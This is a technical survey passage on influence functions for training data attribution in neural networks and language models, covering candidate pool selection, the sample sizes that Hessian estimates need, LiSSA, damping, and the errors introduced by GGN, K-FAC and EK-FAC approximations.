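A keyword filter can reduce the number of sequences to score. Grosse and colleagues tried TF-IDF, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They scored only the top 10,000 sequences for each query, and warn that this "significantly biases the results". If two queries produce different lists, the difference may come from the influences or from the keyword matches. The filter also misses cases where a model has generalised from text on the same theme in different words.

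Influential sequences that a keyword filter could miss seem to be more common in larger models. One query concerned a proposed trade between an AI system's helpfulness and its harmlessness. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequence merely shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the answer. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential sequence discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives. A keyword filter is well suited to finding the first sequence but could easily miss the second.

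Grosse and colleagues therefore switched to unfiltered data. They estimated that for most queries they would need to scan about five million sequences to find ten that scored as high as the filter's top ten, and they scanned at least ten million to be safe. The same random pool can serve every query, and its training gradients can be reused because they don't depend on the query. Keyword filtering selects a different pool for each query, so at 10,000 sequences per query, 500 queries need as many training gradients as one random pool of five million. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that they could hold hundreds of them in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them at once.

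Ruis and colleagues also used a random pool of five million documents, spread evenly over pretraining. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with code that computes a slope. They concluded that the models reason by applying general procedures rather than by retrieving answers.

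A random sample reveals common influences much better than rare ones, which complicates this conclusion. If 50 documents in a corpus state a fact, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. If 100,000 documents demonstrate a procedure, the same sample will contain about 1,000 of them. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the opposite possibility, that the models rely for reasoning on documents so rare that the sample missed them.

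They give several reasons to think this unlikely. The most convincing is that for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to reasoning steps in documents that were in the pool but ranked below the top 500. Sampling can't have caused those low ranks, because it doesn't change the relative order of the documents it includes. This makes their conclusion plausible for simple arithmetic, where the answers are common enough to appear in a sample. The evidence is weaker for the other two kinds of mathematical question, for which they found far fewer answers.

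Stratified sampling keeps rare examples in the pool by fixing how many are included. In their grammatical tests, Sindlinger and colleagues kept the corpus's ratio of relevant to other sentences, and in their factual tests they added every sentence that stated the fact to a fixed random sample. Including every relevant sentence guarantees that there is something to find, but makes the task easier. If 500 irrelevant sentences outscore the best relevant one in the full corpus, a 2% sample contains only about ten of them, and the relevant sentence moves up from 501st place to about 11th.

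A method that does well when searching a small pool of candidates can fail on a much larger one. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested how well TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, finds sentences that state a given fact, using mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues mostly blame the kind of gradient TRAK uses and its failure to normalise gradients by length, weaknesses that the small pool hid. The same caution applies to *Select or Project?* (2026), which tests whether gradients can match a paraphrase to the original training example but searches a reduced candidate set to save computation.

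Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, scored all 365 million passages in the training set of a model with eight billion parameters, so they did not have to choose a pool. It compresses each training gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores the result in an 87-terabyte index that every later query can reuse. For 51.5% of about 5,400 facts, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that stated the fact.

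A keyword search called BM25 did much better on that measure, at 84.5%. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the retrieved passages, the probability of the correct answer rose by 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and only 0.83% for the keyword search's. Li and colleagues' similarity search also found relevant-looking text that had less effect on the model. These tests compare short lists, so they don't prove that a pool of 10,000 keyword matches would exclude the influential passages, but it might exclude some. For moderately common facts, about a fifth of the passages in TrackStar's top ten didn't mention either of the things that the fact relates, although some of these passages were probably noise.

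Chang and colleagues avoided missing examples by searching everything, but this made the scores for all examples less accurate, because 365 million gradients can be stored only if they are heavily compressed. For the eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy was still improving at the largest compressed gradient size they could store.

### Testing a pool by enlarging it

A researcher who can't search the whole training set can still find out whether the pool searched is too small. The simplest way is to shuffle the training set once and score the first 1,000 examples, then the first 2,000, the first 4,000 and so on. Each pool contains the one before it, so no example needs scoring twice and the whole series takes no more compute than the largest pool alone. The model and the curvature sample have to stay fixed. Otherwise the scores will change too, and the researcher won't be able to tell whether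 the new scores or the larger pool altered the list of top-scoring examples.

The rise in the top scores as the searched pool grows is a more useful measure of how concentrated influence is than turnover in the top 20. Under a power law with $a=2$, each doubling of the pool raises the best score by about 41%. Under a normal distribution, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples raises it by only about 6%. A single best score is noisy, so it helps to average the top 20 scores over many queries. Turnover doesn't distinguish the two cases, because whenever a random pool doubles, half of the new top 20 will on average be new examples, whether influence is concentrated or spread evenly.

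The researcher can also track what the study is meant to measure as the pool grows, such as the share of listed examples with the query's label, their average distance from the query, or the effect of removing them. If that quantity levels off, the pool is large enough for that purpose, even though the individual examples keep changing. Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment would track the effect of removal.

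Pools chosen by similarity need a further check, because enlarging them only adds the next-nearest examples and may never reach an influential example that looks nothing like the query. The check is to score a small random sample from outside the pool as well. For example, a pool of 5,000 neighbours from MultiNLI leaves 385,000 examples outside, and 1% of those could be scored. If two of them score higher than the pool's 20th-highest-scoring example, then about 200 of the examples outside the pool probably do. Two is a small count, so the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 700, but even 25 would mean that the pool had missed more than half of the examples above that score.

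## How many training examples does the Hessian estimate need?

Searching the whole training set still gives wrong scores if the sample used to estimate the Hessian is too small. The sample size needed varies by model, because the sample has to be large compared with the number of parameter directions in which the loss curves noticeably. Damping can reduce that number from millions to thousands.

### Directions that a small sample misses

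For a classifier with $C$ classes, the GGN has a simple form, which Klochkov and Liu (2024) give in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's $C$ outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and let $\pi_i$ be the vector of predicted probabilities. For a sample of $m$ examples,

$$G=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}J_i^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_i)-\pi_i\pi_i^{\top}\big)J_i.$$

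The matrix in the middle has $C$ rows, but its rank is at most $C-1$ because adding the same constant to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each example therefore contributes curvature in at most $C-1$ directions, and all $m$ examples together in at most $m(C-1)$.

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Hessian estimate can have curvature in at most 9,000 directions, which can be enough for a last layer. A last layer with 512 inputs has 5,120 weights, and 512 images with linearly independent activations can be enough to measure curvature in 4,608 directions. Changing the weights along the other 512 directions adds the same amount to every class's output, so it never affects a prediction.

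A full ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so 9,000 directions cover less than 0.1% of the parameter space. All 50,000 training images cover at most 450,000 directions, or about 4%. Neither matrix can be inverted without damping. Damping treats all the directions outside the data's coverage alike, which pulls the scores towards gradient similarity.

A sample may also give much less information about the curvature than the limit suggests. With two classes, an example's weight in the GGN is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% but only 0.001 for one of 99.9%. Suppose a sample contains 980 images that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence and 20 for which it gives each class 50%. If their gradients are of similar size, those 20 supply about 84% of the curvature. When a network fits its training data well, only a few dozen examples in a sample of 1,000 may contribute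 much to the estimate.

For language models, the rank limit is much higher, because each predicted token counts as an example and each token in the vocabulary counts as a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 500-token passage could in principle reveal curvature in 25 million directions. But the model assigns almost no probability to most tokens at each position, so the curvature in most of these directions is tiny.

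### Noise does more harm to rankings than bias

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the Hessian, but the inverse of that estimate is biased. For example, if the true curvature in some direction is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the estimate is correct on average. Its inverse is then equally likely to be 2 or 0.67, which averages to 1.33 instead of the correct value of 1.

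For linear regression on zero-mean Gaussian features in $p$ dimensions, the size of this bias is known exactly. The Hessian $H$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the inputs $x$, and if $\hat H$ is the average over $m$ sampled inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat H^{-1}\big]=\frac{m}{m-p-1}\,H^{-1},\qquad m>p+1.$$

Niu, Liao and colleagues (2025) quote the same factor for random Gaussian projections in *Fundamental Bias in Inverting Random Sampling Matrices with Application to Sub-sampled Newton*. With $p=100$, the inverse is on average 2.02 times its correct value for a sample of 200 and 1.11 times for a sample of 1,000. This bias multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

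The ranking suffers because any one sampled inverse differs from its average. To see by how much, rescale the parameters so that $H$ is the identity. The exact score is then $q^{\top}z$, where $q$ and $z$ are the query and training gradients, and the sampled score is $q^{\top}\hat H^{-1}z$. If the training gradients are Gaussian with a covariance proportional to $H$, and the scored examples are not in the curvature sample, the correlation between the two scores is the cosine of the angle between $q$ and $\hat H^{-1}q$. In high dimensions it is about

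$$\sqrt{1-\frac{p}{m}}.$$

The table applies this to $p=100$. The last column gives the expected overlap between the exact and sampled top-20 lists when ranking 50,000 training examples.

| Curvature sample | Average inflation of scores | Correlation with exact scores | Top 20 in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.02 | 0.71 | about 3 |
| 500 | 1.25 | 0.89 | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.95 | about 11 |
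| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.995 | about 17 |

With ten examples per dimension, the correlation is excellent by the standards of most papers, but nearly half of the examples ranked in the top 20 don't belong there. Someone who only wants to know which kinds of examples matter can use a much smaller sample than someone who wants to identify the top few.

If Yadav and Chaudhuri estimated the Hessian from their 1,000 candidates and their last layer had 512 inputs, the same formula would give a correlation of about 0.7. This is only a rough guide because real activations aren't Gaussian and damping would reduce the noise.

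The errors are also largest in the flattest directions, which the inverse Hessian weights most heavily. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia et al., 2021) shows that the variance of the result in a direction with curvature $h$ grows as $1/h^2$, assuming that the sampling noise in the Hessian is equally large in all directions. With Gaussian features, the sampling noise is smaller in flat directions, and the variance grows only as $1/h$.

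### Damping and unusual examples

Damping reduces the noise because directions much flatter than the damping constant barely depend on the estimate. Niu and colleagues' bounds therefore use an effective dimension in place of the number of parameters. If the Hessian has eigenvalues $h_1,\dots,h_p$ and the damping is $\lambda$, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}.$$

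A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its curvature is far above $\lambda$, and almost 0 if its curvature is far below. For example, if 100 directions have curvature 1, another 10,000 have curvature 0.001, and the damping $\lambda$ is 0.1, the effective dimension is about 190, although there are 10,100 parameters.

This effect can be strong in a real network. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Klochkov and Liu estimate that the eigenvalues of the GGN sum to roughly 15,000. With their damping of 5, the effective dimension is therefore at most about 3,000, although the network has 11 million parameters. But damping makes the estimate easier partly by changing what is being estimated, since the damped score doesn't distinguish between directions with curvature well below 5.

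The effective dimension is a good guide to the sample size only if the training examples contribute to the curvature fairly evenly. An example's leverage is the largest share of the damped curvature that it supplies in any one direction, and the leverages of all the training examples add up to the effective dimension. If a single example supplies nearly all the curvature in some direction, its leverage is close to 1, and a uniform sample will probably miss it. In that case, Niu and colleagues' guarantee for uniform sampling requires a sample about as large as the training set.

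They also prove that sampling from real data produces an uneven bias. On average, the sampled inverse is too large in every direction, but it is most inflated where the curvature comes from a few high-leverage examples. The bias therefore raises the scores of unusual examples more than ordinary ones, which changes the ranking.

Giving each sampled example extra weight according to its leverage $\ell$ corrects this bias. When $m$ of $n$ examples are sampled uniformly, the weight is $m/(m-n\ell)$. For a sample of 1,000 out of 50,000, an example with leverage 0.002 gets a weight of 1.11 and one with leverage 0.01 gets a weight of 2. The correction was developed for optimisation, but the same inverse Hessian appears in the influence score. It removes the bias but not the random error of a single sample.

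### LiSSA draws a new batch at every step

A fixed curvature sample sets a limit on accuracy, because solving the equations more precisely only gets closer to the inverse of the wrong matrix. LiSSA avoids this by drawing a new batch at each step. To estimate $u^{*}=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ for a gradient $g$, it starts from some $u_0$ and repeats

$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\big[(\tilde H_t+\lambda I)\,u_{t-1}-g\big],$$

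where $\tilde H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The program never stores $\tilde H_t$, because it can compute the product of $\tilde H_t$ and a vector directly. If the batches all come from the same 1,000 examples, however, LiSSA only approaches the inverse for those 1,000.

Klochkov and Liu show that the average of $u_t$ over many runs converges to $u^{*}$ if $\eta<1/(h_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. This doesn't guarantee that any single run gets close to $u^{*}$.

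Suppose there is one parameter and no damping, with $g=2$. Half the training examples have curvature 0 and half have curvature 8, so $H=4$ and the right answer is $H^{-1}g=0.5$. If each run starts from $u=0$ with $\eta=0.25$ and draws one example per step, the expected value of $u$ is exactly 0.5 from the first step on. But an example with curvature 0 turns $u$ into $u+0.5$, and one with curvature 8 turns it into $0.5-u$, so individual runs drift apart. After 100 steps their standard deviation is about 5, ten times the right answer. With batches of two, the standard deviation settles at 0.5, and using larger batches or averaging over several runs reduces it further.

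The batch therefore has to be large enough to keep the noise from growing. Klochkov and Liu derive these settings for the GGN:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{h_{\max}+\lambda},\qquad |B|\ge \frac{c\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{h_{\max}},\qquad T\approx\frac{2}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $|B|$ is the batch size, $T$ is the number of steps, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues and $c$ is a constant that they set to 2. The batch rule rests on an assumption about how gradients vary within a batch, which they checked on three networks. With damping of 5, they recommend:

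| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Minimum batch | Steps | Total drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 100 images | 150 | 15,000 images |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 30 tokens | 500 | 15,000 tokens |
| Llama-1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 50 tokens | 1,000 | 50,000 tokens |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 200 tokens | 2,000 | 400,000 tokens |

They also list a batch of 5 for ResNet-50, but this is probably a mistake, since their own rule gives about 87.

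A passage of text usually has more than 200 tokens, so one passage per step is enough for these language models. Batches of one are risky for images, although Koh and Liang used them. Guo and colleagues also used batches of one, but for text. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs, which reduces the noise but can't correct for runs that diverge.

These low totals depend heavily on the damping. With damping of 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their small network, the rule gives about 54,000 steps for ResNet-18 instead of 150. At 100 images per step, that is 5.4 million images, or about four passes through ImageNet.

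### What the theory guarantees

The most complete guarantee comes from Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*. They compare the influence computed from $n$ training examples with the influence that an unlimited amount of data would give. They assume a convex loss with a single minimum, curvature that changes only gradually with the parameters, and gradients and Hessians without heavy tails. Logistic regression on bounded inputs meets these conditions if its Hessian is invertible. Once $n$ is large enough, the squared error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

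$$\frac{p_\star^{2}}{\mu_\star\,n}$$

and some logarithmic factors. Here $\mu_\star$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $p_\star$ is another kind of effective dimension, which compares the variance of the gradients with the curvature. It equals the number of parameters when the model is fitted by maximum likelihood and describes the data correctly.

Halving the error takes four times as many examples. The bound doesn't give a required sample size because its constants are unspecified, and it is useless for a neural network whose Hessian has a smallest eigenvalue of zero. It also doesn't separate the effect of using more examples to compute the Hessian from the effect of using more to fit the model, since $n$ is the number of examples used for both.

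In simulations with nine features, the error fell at the predicted rate of $1/n$. In two of three tests on real data, the error followed a different slope but stayed below the bound. For a question-answering language model, the error fell about tenfold as $n$ rose from 40 to 300, but the model was fine-tuned on a different amount of data for each $n$, so the improvement may have come from the model rather than the Hessian.

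Fisher and colleagues find that, for a fixed dataset, more sophisticated solvers reach a precise answer much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, to which LiSSA is equivalent. But a precise solution is only useful if the dataset is large enough to justify it. When they count the error from the limited dataset as well as the error from the solver, the sophisticated methods lose most of their advantage.

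In *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (2023), Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli give another theorem, for a Hessian computed from a subset of the training data while the model and the gradients stay the same. They state conditions under which every training example's score changes by the same factor. If that factor is positive, the ranking stays the same.

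The theorem offers little practical reassurance because its conditions nearly assume its conclusion. If the terms treated as negligible are exactly zero, the first condition requires the full and subset inverse Hessians to send any given training gradient in the same direction, so almost by definition their scores agree up to a factor for each example. The theorem also requires the subset Hessian to be positive definite, but the rank limit prevents this for an undamped GGN computed from a small sample of images in a large network. The theorem gives no sample size, and Kounavis and colleagues only conjecture that enough suitable subsets exist.

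Their suggestion for finding a sample size is more useful. They propose drawing two subsets of the same size and checking whether the resulting scores agree up to a constant factor. If the two subsets give scores with independent errors, the correlation between those scores is the square of each one's correlation with the exact scores. A correlation of 0.5 between the two would imply a correlation of about 0.71 with the exact scores.

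When damping is strong, scores from two samples can agree even if both Hessian estimates are poor. Two tiny samples that miss nearly all the curvature will both give scores close to gradient similarity, so the scores will agree almost perfectly. Comparing scores at several sample sizes, with the damping fixed, is more informative because it shows whether they keep changing as the sample grows.

### Tests that barely depend on the Hessian

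Schioppa and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare a small sample with the full dataset. They approximated the Hessian by its largest eigenvalues, which they found by multiplying vectors by the Hessian 200 times, using 512 examples for each product. Their network had 800,000 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of MNIST after giving 20% of the images random new labels. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, to see whether the mislabelled images ranked highest. The results were almost identical when they used the full dataset for each product.

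This doesn't mean that 512 examples are enough to estimate a Hessian. If each product used a new batch, the 200 products drew about 102,000 images from a training set of 6,000. The method also kept at most 100 eigenvalues, and the directions with the strongest curvature are the easiest to estimate from a small sample.

A more serious problem is that the task hardly requires a Hessian. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a mislabelled image outranks a correctly labelled one, was 98.2% with 100 eigenvalues and 98.6% with random projections of the gradients, which ignore curvature. On a smaller network with 3,000 parameters, Schioppa and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian, and it did worse than an approximation with enough of the largest eigenvalues. They suggest that eigenvalues close to zero spoiled the exact inverse. Results on this task therefore can't show how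 many examples the Hessian estimate needs.

Klochkov and Liu tested their batch rule more directly on ResNet-18. They ran LiSSA for 1,000 steps with batch sizes of 200, 100 and 10. For the batch size of 10, they averaged ten runs to match the amount of data used with a batch size of 100. The scores on 500 test images still settled faster with the two larger batch sizes, so averaging didn't make up for the small batches.

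They also compared LiSSA's scores with solutions of the modified training problem that Bae and colleagues proposed. For some training images the two agreed closely, and for others both were near zero. In a third group both were large but disagreed, perhaps because training had moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, a problem that more examples in the Hessian estimate wouldn't fix.

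Klochkov and Liu tested the effect of a sampled Hessian in a small experiment on OPT. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and measured the similarity of every pair of sentences with and without the inverse Hessian. Including it generally made unrelated sentences look less alike, and paraphrases stood out more clearly from unrelated pairs. They attribute this to the inverse Hessian shrinking the directions that most training gradients share, such as general sentence structure, much as TF-IDF gives less weight to common words.

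Those shared directions have strong curvature, so a modest sample should be enough to find them. This may be why rough Hessian estimates already help. The evidence is limited, though. It comes from only 20 sentences, and the reported step size of 0.003 is three times the maximum that Klochkov and Liu recommend for this model. Either the reported step size is a misprint or Klochkov and Liu's estimate of the largest eigenvalue is too high.

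### Sample sizes in recent work on language models

Recent studies mostly use EK-FAC, and the samples they use to estimate curvature differ in size by a factor of 200. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses 5,000 training examples by default. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) fits the factors on 8,192 sentences to compare two variants of the method. Ruis and colleagues use 100,000 documents for both of their models, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a million data points for the Pythia models.

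Very few published papers seem to test whether these numbers are large enough. *Test of Time* (2025) uses 10,000 documents for a model with seven billion parameters, and cites an appendix by Ruis and colleagues as evidence that scores stay highly correlated when the Hessian comes from a subset. That appendix tests the effects of compressing the query gradients and dividing the EK-FAC matrices into blocks, not of using a subset. It reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with a fuller calculation on a 124-million-parameter model.

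Small samples may work better with K-FAC than with the full GGN. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC replaces a matrix with a million rows by the Kronecker product of two matrices with 1,000 rows each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The rank of the product is the product of the two ranks, so 1,000 independent vectors for each matrix are enough to give the product full rank. Each token supplies one vector for each matrix, so 5,000 passages of 100 tokens supply 500,000 for each. Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, but the sampling noise in the two matrices should still be small.

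The eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC is harder to estimate, because it needs a separate average of squared gradients for each of the million directions. If only one passage in 1,000 has a sizeable gradient in some direction, a sample of 5,000 contains about five such passages, and the estimated curvature could easily be off by 45%. The estimates would be accurate only for directions in which sizeable gradients are common, which again matters most for unusual training examples.

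For large language models, the sample's content may matter more than its size. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) fitted the factors for BLOOM-560m on English Wikipedia alone, although BLOOM's training data covers dozens of languages. In such a sample, the loss would look nearly flat along directions that matter mainly for French text, no matter how many English articles were added, and the inverse Hessian would exaggerate the scores of French passages.

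*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* notes that a shift in the data used to fit EK-FAC alters the scores, and treats the choice of data as a setting to vary. Ruis and colleagues avoided much of this problem because they had access to the pretraining data and could draw their 100,000 documents at random from batches throughout training. When a model's training data is undisclosed, researchers have to guess the mixture, and sampling more examples won't correct a wrong guess.

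## Which approximations to the Hessian change attributions most?

The exact Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, whether or not the training data is subsampled, so researchers usually simplify it in several ways. They replace the Hessian with the GGN, ignore interactions between layers, and approximate each layer's block with EK-FAC or K-FAC. Gradient similarity ignores curvature altogether.

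In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each successive approximation leading to K-FAC. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC usually added the most error to the inverse Hessian. But which step harmed the attribution scores most depended on the network's depth, width and length of training.

### What each step discards

The Hessian has two parts. Let $u_{ik}$ be the network's $k$th output on training example $i$, $J_i$ the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the parameters, and $r_{ik}$ and $B_i$ the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

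$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^{\top}B_iJ_i}_{\text{GGN}}+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2u_{ik}.$$

The GGN drops the second sum. This has little effect when the network fits every training example so well that all the $r_{ik}$ are close to zero, or when the outputs are nearly linear in the parameters, as in very wide networks. The outputs are exactly linear in the last layer's parameters, so the GGN equals the Hessian for last-layer influence functions such as Yadav and Chaudhuri's.

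A network with two weights and output $u=w_2w_1x$ shows what gets lost. Suppose both weights and the input are 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$ and the true value $y$ is 0.5. The Hessian and the GGN are

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, and the GGN has 2 and 0. The negative curvature comes entirely from the prediction error, and it would vanish if $y$ were 1.

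The next step keeps only each layer's block of the GGN and sets everything else to zero. For a network with eight layers of equal size, this reduces the computation needed for inversion by a factor of 64. In the example, this step turns $G$ into the identity matrix. The full GGN has zero curvature in the direction that raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ equally, because the output stays the same, but the block-diagonal version has a curvature of 1 there. The step is harmless if changes to different layers affect the outputs in unrelated ways.

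These two steps overlap in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Hong and colleagues point out that, in these networks, the part of the Hessian that the GGN drops only links different layers. Using the GGN therefore loses nothing extra if those links will be discarded anyway.

K-FAC then simplifies the block for each layer. The gradient for one weight is the layer's input $a$ at one end of it times the gradient $s$ at the other end, so the block is an average of products. K-FAC replaces this with a product of averages:

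$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\otimes ss^{\top}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[ss^{\top}\big].$$

K-FAC's curvature equals the true curvature if the inputs $a$ and gradients $s$ are independent. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two training examples. If the first has $a=2$ and $s=1$ and the second has $a=1$ and $s=2$, the true curvature is 4. If the first has $a=s=2$ and the second has $a=s=1$, it is 8.5. K-FAC gives 6.25 in both cases because it discards which input went with which gradient.

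EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one again:

$$G_\ell\approx U\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda^{*})\,U^{\top},\qquad \lambda^{*}_k=\mathbb{E}\big[(U^{\top}g_\ell)_k^2\big],$$

where $g_\ell$ is the layer's gradient and $U$ holds the eigenvectors. This gives the right answer for the single weight, but it can't help when the eigenvectors themselves are wrong. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two examples. One has inputs $(2,1)$ and output gradients $(2,1)$, and the other has $(2,-1)$ for both. The gradients for the four weights are $(4,2,2,1)$ and $(4,-2,-2,1)$. K-FAC and EK-FAC both give curvatures of 16, 4, 4 and 1, but the true eigenvalues are 17, 8, 0 and 0. The two middle weights always have equal gradients, so raising one and lowering the other follows a flat direction, and neither method can represent it.

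Both methods compute gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, because using the true labels would give a different matrix from the GGN. To save time, most programs sample only one label per input. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* lists this as a further source of error.

Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity reduces influence functions to gradient similarity. This is harmless only if the loss curves about equally in every direction that the gradients use, or if the damping is so strong that differences in curvature no longer matter.

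### The cost of each step

Hong and colleagues trained small, fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and used 179 other images as queries. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half, or 5,000 networks. The main network had eight layers of 16 units and only about 3,000 parameters, so they could compute the exact Hessian.

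They measured the error of an approximation $\hat H$ by applying its inverse and then the true Hessian to each training gradient $v$, which should give back $v$:

$$\text{error}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

Approximations with a lower error generally had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did best, closely followed by the GGN, then the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table gives each step's share of the total increase in error and drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for three lengths of training.

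| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

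Hong and colleagues describe the LDS figures as percentage points, but the figures add up to 100 in every setting, so they must be shares of the total change. When the total change is small, even a large share is a small loss in LDS. The methods' LDS values were closer together after 1,000 epochs than after 10, so the 47% in the last column matters less than it seems to.

The abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. The paper's tables support the first claim better than the second. They cover eight settings: the three in the table, two shallower networks and three widths. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC contributed the most error in six of the eight. But it never accounted for more than 46% of the LDS loss, and it caused the largest LDS loss in only two settings. Dropping the links between layers caused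 the largest loss in three, switching to the GGN in two, and moving to EK-FAC in one.

After 10 epochs of training, switching to the GGN added only 4% of the error but caused 72% of the drop in LDS. This is the most surprising result, because most implementations use the GGN without testing it. The network still made large prediction errors at that stage, so the part of the Hessian that the GGN drops was also large. The GGN may therefore be unreliable for explaining briefly trained networks, at least for networks this small.

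A step's share of the error poorly predicted its share of the loss in LDS, perhaps partly because of how the error was measured. Suppose an approximation halves the curvature in two directions, from 1 to 0.5 and from 0.01 to 0.005. For a gradient with equal components in both directions, the two changes add equally to the error, but the second changes the influence score 100 times as much because computing the score involves dividing by the curvature.

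Hong and colleagues found that depth had a larger effect than width. As they went from one layer to eight, the error rose and the LDS fell for every method, and the links between layers made up a much larger part of the GGN. Theoretical work they cite predicts that these links become negligible when there are many classes, but it covers only randomly initialised networks with at most one hidden layer.

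The experiment used tiny networks, and Hong and colleagues expect that the order of the methods could change in larger ones. They ignored every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 and inverted the rest exactly, without using damping or trying other cutoffs. A direction with a curvature of 0.00011 therefore gets a weight of about 9,100, while one with 0.00009 gets a weight of zero. K-FAC can easily move a direction across the cutoff, which may explain some of its poor performance, and ordinary damping might have reduced this effect. Conclusions about transformers need separate evidence, such as Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison of three approximations in language models.

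### Correcting EK-FAC's answer

If dropping the links between layers and using EK-FAC both do harm, undoing them should improve the scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests this with a method called ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it step by step:

$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\,(G_{\mathrm{EK}}+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)u_{t-1}-g\big].$$

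Here $g$ is the query gradient, $\tilde G_t$ is the GGN of a fresh batch and $G_{\mathrm{EK}}$ is the EK-FAC approximation. The EK-FAC factor makes the steps longer in flat directions and shorter in sharply curved ones. Without this factor, the iteration is LiSSA.

ASTRA can converge much faster than LiSSA. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, with no damping and a step size of 1. LiSSA removes all the error in the sharp direction in one step, but takes about 700 steps to halve the error in the flat direction. If EK-FAC overestimates the flat curvature by a factor of two, ASTRA halves the error in that direction in one step. In practice, ASTRA uses smaller steps and needs 200 to 300 per query.

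ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all of the settings tested. It reached about 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged the scores from several trained networks. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where ASTRA reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25, both with averaging. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same at every position. ASTRA's corrections use the actual GGN, so they don't depend on either assumption.

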